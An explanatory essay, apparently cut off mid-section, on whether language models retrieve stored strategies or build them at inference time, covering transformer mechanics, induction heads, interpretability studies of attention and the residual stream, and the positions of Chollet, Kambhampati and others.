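# Whether language models store strategies or generate them at inference time, and what the residual stream and attention contribute

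## The question, and how a transformer produces one token

A large language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Almost all of today's models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Developers train such a model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) a little at a time to improve its predictions. When training ends, the weights stop changing, so the model uses the same weights for every later question, whatever its language or subject.

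Users nevertheless ask these models questions that nobody has written down before, and often get correct answers. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that training stores a vast number of patterns in the weights, and that a prompt (the text a user supplies) does little more than select the right ones. Others think that training also produces general procedures, and that a model can work out an answer, or even a method for finding one, at inference time, meaning while it generates text. A strategy here is a way of doing a task, such as carrying the one in addition or checking a proof line by line. The question is whether the model already contains the strategy or constructs one when it receives the prompt.

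The question is too loose to answer as worded, because everything a model does can be described as either retrieved from storage or newly computed. Following how a transformer produces a single token shows why.

### One forward pass

A small program called the tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "The capital of Bolivia is" into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of around 100,000. Suppose it yields five tokens here, one per word. Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the model uses that number to fetch a vector (a list of numbers) from the embedding table. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each vector contained 12,288 numbers. This step is a lookup, meaning that a matching input returns a stored output. The token "is" fetches the same vector in every sentence, so at this stage the last position holds no information about Bolivia.

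The model now has five columns of numbers, one for each token position, and it passes them through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer changes the vector x at a position in two steps:

x ← x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x ← x + feed-forward(x)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* explains that the name comes from the plus sign, because each layer adds its contribution to the vector rather than overwriting it. Later layers can therefore read what earlier ones added.

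Attention is the only step at which positions communicate. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights and gets three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

share(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

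where d is the length of a key. The head then sums the values vⱼ in proportion to their shares, and a further matrix turns the sum into a vector that the layer adds to x. In the example, a head at "is" whose query matches the key at "Bolivia" copies information about Bolivia to the last position. Without some such head, the model would have no means of telling Bolivia from Belgium when it came to predict the next word. (Most recent models also work the order of the words into this step, by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on their position.)

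The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. Its first matrix compares x with thousands of patterns, a simple nonlinear function σ suppresses the weak matches, and a second matrix adds a particular vector for each pattern that did match:

feed-forward(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

Many patterns match at once, to different degrees, and the layer outputs the sum of their contributions. That sum may be a vector that is not itself stored anywhere in the weights, so "lookup" is an understandable but imperfect description.

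After the last layer the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for every token t in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score zₜ, and the scores become probabilities:

p(t) = exp(zₜ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

The operator sets the temperature, T; a low value concentrates the probability on the top candidates. Each computation from tokens to probabilities is one forward pass. For example, Bolivia's seat of government is La Paz and its constitutional capital is Sucre, so a model predicting the name of its capital might give 0.6 to " La", 0.3 to " Suc" and spread the rest over the other tokens (illustrative figures).

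Ordinary software outside the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws " La", it appends that to the prompt and the model runs again on six tokens, and now " Paz" has nearly all the probability. The model writes a whole essay this way, with one forward pass per token. It does not redo its work on the earlier positions, because it keeps their keys and values in a key-value cache, which each new position reads through attention. A later pass therefore receives from an earlier one both the token that the sampler drew and the cached results of computation that never appeared as text. People who argue about what a model can "remember" from one word to the next often leave out the cache.

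The model's weights are the embedding table, the matrices in every layer and the output vectors, on the order of 10¹² numbers in a very large model. They stay the same whether the text is about Bolivia or Belgium. The activations are everything the model computes from the weights on a given text, including the residual stream, the queries, keys and values, the pattern matches, and the attention shares, which engineers confusingly call "attention weights". Training can store a strategy only in the weights, and in that sense everything the model learned in training is stored. But the model computes every number on the way to " La" afresh, apart from the vectors it fetches in the first step. Neither fact shows whether the weights hold answers, rules of thumb or methods.

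To find that out, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, read from the forward pass or intervene in it. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some property from the activations, such as the continent the country is on. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average to see which predictions get worse. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher could save the vector at "Peru" from the prompt "The capital of Peru is", insert it at "Bolivia" in the original run, and see whether the model now favours Lima. If it does, that vector causes the choice of country, which a probe can't show.

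### What "stored" and "generated" can mean

The simplest thing a model could store is an answer. François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, gives a well-known example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. For a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it would say that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same when a user asked which weighs more. The web is full of the trick question with one kilo of each, and ChatGPT gave the answer to that question even though the weights had changed, which marks the case as lookup. Developers later patched this prompt.

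A model could also store many heuristics, rules that each cover a limited range of inputs and supply only part of an answer, and combine them at inference time. In the Bolivia prompt, one rule might raise the scores of city names after the words "capital of", and another might raise the scores of everything related to Bolivia, including Sucre and llamas. Neither rule contains the answer, but each layer adds to the residual stream, so the two contributions add up and La Paz and Sucre score higher than Lima or llamas. Such a model would be able to handle new prompts, but it would make mistakes when the rules' combined scores favour the wrong answer. For example, if a user asked for the largest city in Bolivia, the rules for cities and for Bolivia would together still favour La Paz, although the correct answer is Santa Cruz.

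An algorithm is a procedure that gives correct outputs on new inputs because it computes the right intermediate values. The standard example is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025), which calls for more research on the algorithms inside language models, cites work in which small transformers learned to do such sums with circular embeddings, which represent each number as an angle. The network combines two angles using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b, then gives the highest score to the number whose angle matches the total. The procedure is stored in the weights and can be applied to sums that were absent from training.

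Finally, the procedure itself may be new. Suppose a prompt defines a ⊕ b as "double a, then add b" and asks for 3 ⊕ 4. The weights may well store doubling and adding, but they can't store this meaning of ⊕, which somebody has just made up. The model has to combine the steps in the order the prompt gives. A model can also take the steps from its own earlier output. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet proposed that o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, did this on visual puzzles, each with its own rule. He suggested that the model searched through possible chains of thought (reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer), and that the chain it arrived at served as a program that no one had stored. He said he was speculating about how o3 worked.

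The boundaries are not sharp. A set of heuristics that covers every case is in practice an algorithm, and a procedure made up at inference time still uses stored steps. A single reply may well involve all of these, with a memorised name, some arithmetic and a format taken from the prompt. The question is better asked about a particular task in a particular model than about language models in general.

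### Why there can be no complete table

With its weights fixed, a language model is a function from prompts to next-token probabilities. In principle, a table with one row per prompt could therefore behave exactly like the model. Could the model itself be such a table?

A language model could not store a separate answer for every possible prompt, because there are far more prompts than weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. A large model has roughly 10¹² weights. Even if each weight held a complete answer, the model would cover only one prompt in 10⁸⁸.

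Sums are a better example, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish and a table needs rows only for text that people might write. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers and so about 10²⁰ pairs of them, each a sensible addition problem with one right answer. That is about a hundred million problems for each weight. Training could have shown the model only a tiny fraction of them, since even a training text of 10¹⁴ tokens made up entirely of such sums would contain fewer than one in a million.

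Whether a model could have stored the answers to addition problems depends on the length of the numbers. Four-digit numbers form only 81 million pairs, and a trillion weights could easily hold the answers to all of them, so a good score on four-digit sums doesn't rule out a stored table. Chollet's textbook puts the accuracy of language models on digit addition, without a code interpreter, at about 70 per cent, and higher for more common digits. That figure is old for the field. But if a model got even 70 per cent of randomly chosen ten-digit sums right, its weights could not be holding a table of the answers. The higher accuracy on common digits separately suggests that the models don't use an exact algorithm, which would work equally well on all digits.

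So far this rules out only a store with one entry per question, not a compressed store. Column addition, for example, needs only a table with 200 rows (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry) and a rule for applying it from right to left. Together these replace 10²⁰ separate entries. Heuristics can also be combined, and 67 independent yes-or-no rules are enough to tell 10²⁰ cases apart. A store might also interpolate, filling in an unseen case from its stored neighbours. In arithmetic, interpolation would produce a recognisable pattern of errors. Neighbouring sums have similar sizes, so the leading digits would tend to be right, but the last digit changes with every step and would often be wrong.

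We would expect an algorithm or a good set of heuristics to produce correct answers to new questions, and interpolation to do so to some extent. To tell these apart, we have to look at which errors a model makes as inputs become unfamiliar, or examine its internal computations.

### The positions people hold

People who call language models lookup tables mean different things by it, all of them weaker than the complete table, which no one prominent defends.

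*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished note, gives the simplest version of the idea that models store strategies. It predicts that a model succeeds at a task "if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks". Models have seen more than any human but generalise worse, so the rarity of a task, relative to its difficulty, should matter more for them than for people. The note's example is "chmess", which is chess with altered rules. A human player might do slightly worse at chmess than at chess, while a language model should do much worse. The theory may also explain why models do worse on tasks that take people a long time. Long tasks have more parts, and a single part that is too rare can make the model fail the whole task. If each part has a 2 per cent chance of being too rare, a task with ten parts has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such part,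 and a task with a hundred parts has only a 13 per cent chance.

The phrase "sufficiently similar" needs an independent measure of similarity, because without one we can explain any success afterwards by saying that the task must have been close enough. One concession in the note is that models can do a rare task if it splits into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia. But something has to split the task, and if a model can find the right pieces and the right order for a task it has not met, it has assembled a strategy from familiar parts.

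A more mechanical proposal, posted on a discussion forum in 2026, describes a model as a giant lookup table whose entries are circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform an identifiable step of computation. In this picture, the circuits are shallow because one forward pass allows only so many steps in sequence. One circuit's output can serve as another's input, and many circuits share the same neurons, which causes some interference. A quick, highly parallel match with the prompt determines which circuits run. The proponent's evidence was that models tend to try one strategy after another on hard problems and seldom use the details of a failure to construct a better one. The proponent also guessed, with heavy caveats, that a model with a trillion weights holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. Near that ceiling, there would be about a thousand circuits for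 every weight, so the circuits would have to share most of their parts, unlike the entries in an ordinary lookup table.

Critics also raised better objections. One was that shallow parts don't imply a shallow whole, since very simple gates can be wired together to run any program. The clock-face algorithm is shallow too, needing only one layer of attention, yet it generalises perfectly well, so depth is the wrong thing to look at. The proposal also emphasised how little information one token carries from each forward pass to the next, and critics answered that later positions also read the internal states of earlier ones through attention. This is correct as a description of the key-value cache, but a layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, so a chain of such steps must end at the last layer. The proponent granted that long chains of thought allow far more sequential computation,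 and that this might make the whole picture moot.

Chollet's position is the most developed, and it has changed over time. In 2023, in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, he compared a language model to a database that holds programs as well as facts. The programs are functions from vectors to vectors, and the prompt is a query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words about rewriting in a style are the key that locates a program, and the poem and Shakespeare are its inputs. The database is also continuous, with intermediate programs between any two stored ones, so a user can get out more than training put in, though not all of it will be accurate or make sense. Chollet offered this as one mental model among several. As evidence, he pointed to models' sensitivity to wording, since a model that understood the request should respond the same way to "rewrite"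 and "rephrase".

That argument is weaker than it looks. Sensitivity to wording shows that the selection of a procedure is fuzzy, but the selected procedure could be anything from a brittle template to a fully general algorithm. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet separately argues that a network is a chain of continuous geometric transformations, which are a poor fit for discrete step-by-step logic such as carrying a digit. The clock-face networks refute this as a general principle, because they use angles and cosines, which are continuous, to get exact answers about whole numbers. But addition on a clock face involves no carrying, and those networks performed no other task, so Chollet's claim about long addition in large language models still has to be settled by experiment.

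Chollet thinks the most important question is whether a system can handle novelty. In a statement reposted as *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he says that "Can language models reason?" is in many ways the wrong question, and that one should ask whether they are confined to memory and interpolation or can adapt beyond what they know. His answer for models up to GPT-4o was that they only "memorize, fetch, apply". He changed his answer for o3, writing in December 2024 that the model recombined its knowledge into new programs at test time. Others at the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the puzzle contest, have since gone further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes a model that turned unfamiliar game environments into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state of play. Chollet still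 thinks models have a store of programs, but he no longer claims that deployed systems only fetch from it.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, has been less willing to change his position. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls what models do "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which indexes its records and returns them exactly, a language model reconstructs a likely completion word by word, with no guarantee that the result is true. He likens the models to n-gram models, an older technique that predicts a word from counts of which words followed the preceding n − 1 in a body of text, and he describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3001-gram model. This is a fair description of the input and output, since the model takes in 3,000 tokens and produces a distribution over the next one. The counting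 argument is a problem for it as a description of the mechanism, because with 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ contexts of that length, and almost none of them occurs in any text. The dispute is about how a model makes predictions for contexts that have no counts, and calling the retrieval "approximate" doesn't explain that.

In an article for *Communications of the ACM*, Kambhampati compares language models to job candidates who have studied the interviewers' question bank. To test for this, his group took standard planning problems and disguised the names of the actions and objects while keeping the logic the same. The new names would not affect a program that searches for a plan, but they would remove the cues a program needs to retrieve a similar plan from memory. He took GPT-4's poor results as a sign of retrieval, and in a later talk, *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* (Lucy Family Institute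 for Data & Society, 2025), he still warns against crediting "n-gram models on steroids" with planning. However, a model might also fail because it cannot connect a sound planning procedure to unfamiliar words, much as a student who can solve equations in x may stall when the letter is ξ.

Others think that some of what models learn is properly general. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models are more than massive look-up tables, though it grants that they are look-up tables in a sense, that they map inputs directly to outputs, and that they often seem to rely on memorisation. It cites small transformers that learned general algorithms for modular and binary addition, and a version of Google's PaLM model that became good at hard quantitative problems after further training on technical text. It also cites sudden jumps in ability as models grow,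 which are hard to explain if a model only memorises more and more.

The jumps are the weakest of these pieces of evidence. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.8, and a larger model does so with probability 0.95. If the digits are independent and the grader accepts only perfect answers, the score rises from 11 to 60 per cent, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the model. The small transformers are the strongest evidence, because researchers could examine the network's internals and find the procedure. But they were not language models, and they were trained for a long time on one narrow task.

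Eberle and colleagues want a catalogue of the basic operations that models use and of how models combine them, but they report that few studies have examined which algorithms language models learn. They find evidence that models can combine operations in general, but also persistent failures. They also mention what statisticians call amortised inference, which fits neither storage nor generation at inference time. A model that has met a kind of problem often enough may compress the whole routine for solving it into one direct mapping, so that what was once a computation looks like recall. Most of the detailed work they cite concerns models such as GPT-2 small or toy transformers, because a network has to be small before anyone can account for what its weights do.

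## From tables to algorithms: transformers with zero, one and two layers

In a small enough transformer, we can see exactly where lookup ends. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained models with zero, one and two layers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They left out the feed-forward layers, so each layer contained only attention. The models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and typically 12 attention heads per layer, with 768 numbers in each vector.

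### No layers: a table of pairs

A model with no layers goes straight from the current token's embedding vector to the scores. If the matrix W_E holds the embedding vectors and W_U the output vectors, the whole model is

scores = W_U W_E t

where t is a list of 50,000 numbers with a one at the current token and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by t picks out one column of W_U W_E. The product is therefore a table of which token follows which, and training pushes its entries towards the logarithms of those frequencies. "Obama" gets a high score after "Barack", whatever came before "Barack", because nothing moves between positions.

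This is plainly lookup, but training doesn't set the entries one by one. The table has 2.5 billion entries, while W_U and W_E together contain only about 77 million numbers, so changing one entry usually changes others. Larger transformers contain the same table, because the residual stream carries the embedding vector to the output without passing it through any layer. In those models, it mostly covers pairs that the rest of the model doesn't predict by more general rules.

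### One layer: where to look and what to copy

To analyse the one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out its equation until each term described one route from the input tokens to the scores. They call this path expansion. Write tⱼ for the token at position j. An attention layer adds a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, so afterwards the residual stream at position i is

xᵢ = W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ≤ᵢ shareₕ(i, j) · W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

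where h runs over the heads. W_OVʰ combines the matrix that produces a head's values with the matrix that carries the result back to the residual stream. (Software applies the second matrix after summing the values, but McCormick (2025) finds it clearer to treat it as part of the value, and the result is the same.) Multiplying by W_U gives

scoresᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ≤ᵢ shareₕ(i, j) · (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

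The first term is the table of pairs again. Each head adds a column from a table of its own for every earlier token, scaled by that token's share of attention. The shares depend on how well queries match keys, and this comparison expands in the same way, leaving aside scaling and word order:

qᵢ · kⱼ = tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E) tⱼ

where W_QKʰ combines the head's query and key matrices. A head therefore has two separate parts. The query-key circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E, determines how strongly each current token attends to each possible earlier token. The output-value circuit, W_U W_OVʰ W_E, determines how an earlier token changes the scores of possible next tokens once the head attends to it.

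Together the two circuits give rules of the form "A … B, then C", which the researchers call skip-trigrams. If A appeared earlier and B is the current token, the head raises the score of C. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one rule raises the score of "nes", which helps spell Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Most heads specialised in copying. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model tended to raise the scores of the tokens they attended to, and they attended mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next.

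The rules also produce characteristic mistakes. A full table of triples would need about 10¹⁴ entries, but a head has only its two smaller tables, so its adjustment for A, B and C is roughly a product f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, C), in which no factor contains both B and C. A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The table of pairs or another head may partly correct this, but Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights. We would expect this kind of error from stored heuristics whose contributions add up.

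One layer can do a little more than add such rules together. Suppose every text has "red" or "blue", then "up" or "down", then "so", and the next word is "yes" after "red up" and "blue down" but "no" after the other two combinations. Each earlier word on its own leaves "yes" at 50 per cent, so no sum of skip-trigrams can solve the task, but two attention heads can. If "blue" is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second word, adding "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second head attends to "red" in the same way if it is present, and otherwise adds "no" for "up" and "yes" for "down". This works because each head's attention weights must add up to one, so when a head attends strongly to one position, its rules for the others have almost no effect. In an informal check, pairs and skip-trigrams described trained one-layer models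 only moderately well.

We also can't always tell what an entry is for. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, this time including a feed-forward layer. They expanded it into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and output scores. The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest entry for "IN" in its table of pairs is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the entry can only make predictions worse. No route through the model ranks "E" first. The top-scoring continuation is " Mrs" on the direct route, "ely" through attention and "ATION" through the feed-forward layer, but "E" is the only one that scores fairly highly on all three.

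The likely cause is compression. This model's table of pairs has 16.8 million entries, which have to pass through vectors of 256 numbers, so some bad entries remain as a side effect of learning good ones. To separate the good from the bad, Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changed the model's output probabilities and, for samples of connections, whether removing it raised or lowered the loss. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats. Removing the 70 per cent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the size of a connection's effect was a poor guide to its usefulness. The connections with the largest effects were helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed over a wide middle range.

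Pruning therefore didn't leave a short list of rules. In a random sample, about 48 per cent of connections helped on average. Keeping only those whose benefit was statistically clear would still leave tens of millions to interpret, in a model far smaller than any in commercial use. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units than tokens and their current features would give a shorter description. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have removed some of the noise.

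### Two layers: the induction head

A second layer can add more skip-trigrams, and many second-layer heads do roughly that. But second-layer heads read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output, which can alter their queries, keys or values. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, the important change was to the keys, and it made possible a mechanism they named the induction head.

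Take four tokens drawn at random, "lamp orbit seven glue", and suppose that none of the adjacent pairs ever occurred in training. The prompt contains the sequence once and then begins to repeat it:

| Position | Token | What a first-layer head adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | (nothing useful) |
| 2 | orbit | the previous token was "lamp" |
| 3 | seven | the previous token was "orbit" |
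| 4 | glue | the previous token was "seven" |
| 5 | lamp | the previous token was "glue" |
| 6 | orbit | the previous token was "lamp" |

The first-layer head always attends to the previous position and copies its token forward. Position 3 now holds its own token, "seven", and a record that "orbit" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head forms its keys from these records but its queries from the current token. The query from "orbit" at position 6 therefore matches the key at position 3. The head attends there, and its output-value circuit copies "seven", raising that token's score. The model appends "seven", and the same steps then produce "glue".

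In symbols, the second-layer comparison between positions i and j now contains the term

tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ W_E tⱼ₋₁

where W_OVᵖʳᵉᵛ belongs to the head that attends to the previous token. If the matrices in the middle respond strongly when the two tokens are the same, the term is large wherever the token before j matches the token at i.

A table of pairs can't do this, however large it is, because its column for "orbit" gives the same scores in every prompt. If another prompt contains "lamp orbit glue seven lamp orbit", the correct next token is "glue", but the weights are the same. Averaged over random sequences, any fixed table gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 50,000. After 100 different random tokens, a head in a one-layer model that copies every earlier token could raise this to about 1 in 100, but it has no record of which token followed "orbit". (A head that attended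 a fixed distance back could continue the sequence, but only if every repeat had the same length.) An induction head can in principle bring the probability close to one.

Elhage and colleagues ran this test on their two-layer model, using a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads attended where the theory predicted. The model meets the definition of an algorithm because it computes an intermediate value (the record of the previous token) and applies one procedure to combinations of tokens it has never seen. The weights store how to match and copy, while the fact that "seven" follows "orbit" exists only in the activations.

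Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if its size grows with the length of the text. If the model has h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to the text length n. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only as the logarithm of n.

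In the proof, Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which one and can send only one message. They construct a text in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's symbols. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and another at the end, so a model that performs induction must output that bit. In a one-layer model, each head produces a single weighted average over all positions, so Alice can send her part of the average as one vector and one number per head, and Bob can complete the calculation. This message would let Bob recover any bit he chose, so it must be at least as long as the list. A two-layer model avoids this constraint because its first layer attaches each token to the next position before the second layer takes the average. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a similar result for checking whether brackets balance.

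The theorem alone doesn't explain why the toy models needed two layers, because with 12 heads, 768 numbers per vector and 16 bits per number, hmp is about 147,000, far above their limit of 2,048 tokens. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence at ordinary sizes, from models trained on sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself, and single-layer models did not.

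### Induction heads in larger models

A mechanism for repeating random tokens would matter little if larger models seldom used it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers of different sizes through training to find out. They tested each head on repeated random sequences and counted it as an induction head if it attended to the token that had come next last time and raised that token's score. They also measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, as a rough gauge of how much it learned from the text it was reading. (This is a broader measure than whether a model can learn a task from examples.)

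Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, models with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads, and the gap between their loss early and late in a text grew just as abruptly, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Over the same period, predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book improved for the end of "Dursleys", which appears repeatedly, but got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

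Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

new kⱼ = a · kⱼ + (1 − a) · kⱼ₋₁

with a learned in training. This gives a single layer the shifted keys that induction requires. One-layer models now showed the improvement they had previously lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from small models, and in those without feed-forward layers almost all the learning from context disappeared with the induction heads.

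The evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context was much weaker for large models, where it was only correlational. The researchers had no ablations of their full-scale models and sometimes only 15 snapshots from the whole of training. They also acknowledged that the abrupt change might mark when a model learns to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one of the results.

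Later work supported the basic mechanism but showed that it was more complicated. Several groups reproduced the results, and Elhage and colleagues corrected a software error that had hidden some connections in their two-layer model. Two of that model's induction heads also depended on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced predictions for 100 prompts backwards through GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 12-layer model from 2019. Previous-token heads were among the sources of the induction heads' keys in 98 per cent of cases, which agrees with earlier patching experiments. The method measures how much a component contributes, which can differ from its causal effect. First-layer components contributed heavily whether or not the prompt contained the task.

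The title of that paper by Chen and colleagues means that attention and feed-forward layers both match a vector against keys and add up the corresponding values. Those keys and values are fixed weights in a feed-forward layer, but in attention the model computes them from the prompt. An induction head does look up "seven", but in a table that the model made while reading the prompt.

### Why a head attends where it does

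The two-layer analysis doesn't carry over directly to full-sized models. Feed-forward layers, which the toy models lacked, hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights. In a deep model, queries and keys also depend on everything that earlier layers have added, so a table of tokens no longer describes them. Anthropic later traced many feed-forward computations in its production models but took the attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the analysis showed that it had attended to the earlier "Sally" but not why.

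Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing step with a method called query-key attribution. They describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, directions that researchers can associate with a recognisable property, such as being the name of an aunt or uncle. If feature a has direction dₐ and strength fₐ(i) at position i, the match between a query at i and a key at j is approximately

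Σₐ Σᵦ fₐ(i) · fᵦ(j) · dₐᵀ W_QK dᵦ

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. This is the same expansion as in the one-layer model, with features instead of tokens, and the largest terms show which pairs of properties drew the head's attention.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the first step was much as in the toy model. A group of heads copied "Aunt" forward to "Sally", where it became a feature for a token that comes after "Aunt". These heads matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", rather than simply attending one place back. At the second "Aunt", other heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they found a literal match between "Mary"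 and a feature for the token after "Mary", and a separate match between aunt-or-uncle features. So the large model uses several overlapping rules for induction, some about exact tokens and some about meaning.

These explanations are still incomplete. The method accounts for the match at each position, but a head's share of attention also depends on the matches at other positions, and researchers have to inspect those by hand. The Aunt Sally analysis also left out word order, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts. To change the answer, the researchers had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

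The method also revealed attention heads that check an answer. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used one set of heads that responds when two properties agree and another that responds when they conflict. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed its answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped it judge "18+5=23" by matching features for numbers five apart with the "5" in the question. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model had first calculated the sum.

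## The residual stream: what the running state at one position holds

The heads in the Aunt Sally example matched features, and those features were directions in the residual stream. The two steps by which layer l updates the stream at one token position fit on one line:

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here aₗ comes from the layer's attention heads and fₗ from its feed-forward layer. Substituting the rule into itself, from the last layer L back to the first, gives

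x_L = x₀ + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + … + a_L + f_L

Layers at the same position can pass information to each other only through this sum. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Each layer rescales the vector to a standard length before processing it, so an earlier addition has less effect as the sum grows.

Suppose an early component writes to the stream with a matrix W_out and a later one reads from it with a matrix W_in. If z is the early component's internal activity, the later one receives W_in W_out z, plus whatever it reads from the rest of the sum. The product W_in W_out acts as a direct connection between the two, although it isn't stored in the model as a matrix. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights, and the induction head depended on one to read what the previous-token head had written. When the product is zero, the later component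 receives nothing from the earlier one. Several pairs of components can therefore use the same vector without interfering with each other, each pair in its own subspace. A single attention head in GPT-3 writes to only 128 of the 12,288 dimensions, which leaves most of them for other heads.

The feed-forward layers soon use up that room. GPT-3 has 49,152 pattern-matching units (neurons) in each of its 96 feed-forward layers, or about 4.7 million in total, and they all write to the same 12,288 numbers.

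Models seem to cope through superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. Only 12,288 directions can be exactly perpendicular in GPT-3's residual stream, but nearly perpendicular ones are far more plentiful. If we chose a million directions at random, the closest pair would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07. The cost is interference. A component that reads the strength of feature a, with direction dₐ, gets

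fₐ + Σᵦ≠ₐ fᵦ (dₐ · dᵦ)

and the second term is an error. If k other features are active at the same strength and their directions are random, the error is typically √(k / 12,288) of the signal. That is 9 per cent for 100 features, but for 12,000 features the error would be as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. It also means that no single number in the vector need stand for anything, so researchers have to look for directions.

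### Two lenses

The output vectors provide a natural set of directions to try. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the state after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

logit lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(x))

where norm is the usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. This works well in late layers, where little remains to be added. It works less well earlier on, because an early layer may write a concept in a direction that later layers have yet to convert into the direction of the corresponding word.

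Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring what each direction eventually does to the output. Their Jacobian lens starts from a matrix of derivatives, which gives the change in every number of the final state when each number of the intermediate state changes slightly. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, averaged this matrix over a thousand prompts, and over all pairs of a position t and a position t′ at or after it:

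Jₗ = average of ∂x_L(t′) / ∂xₗ(t)

Jacobian lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗ x))

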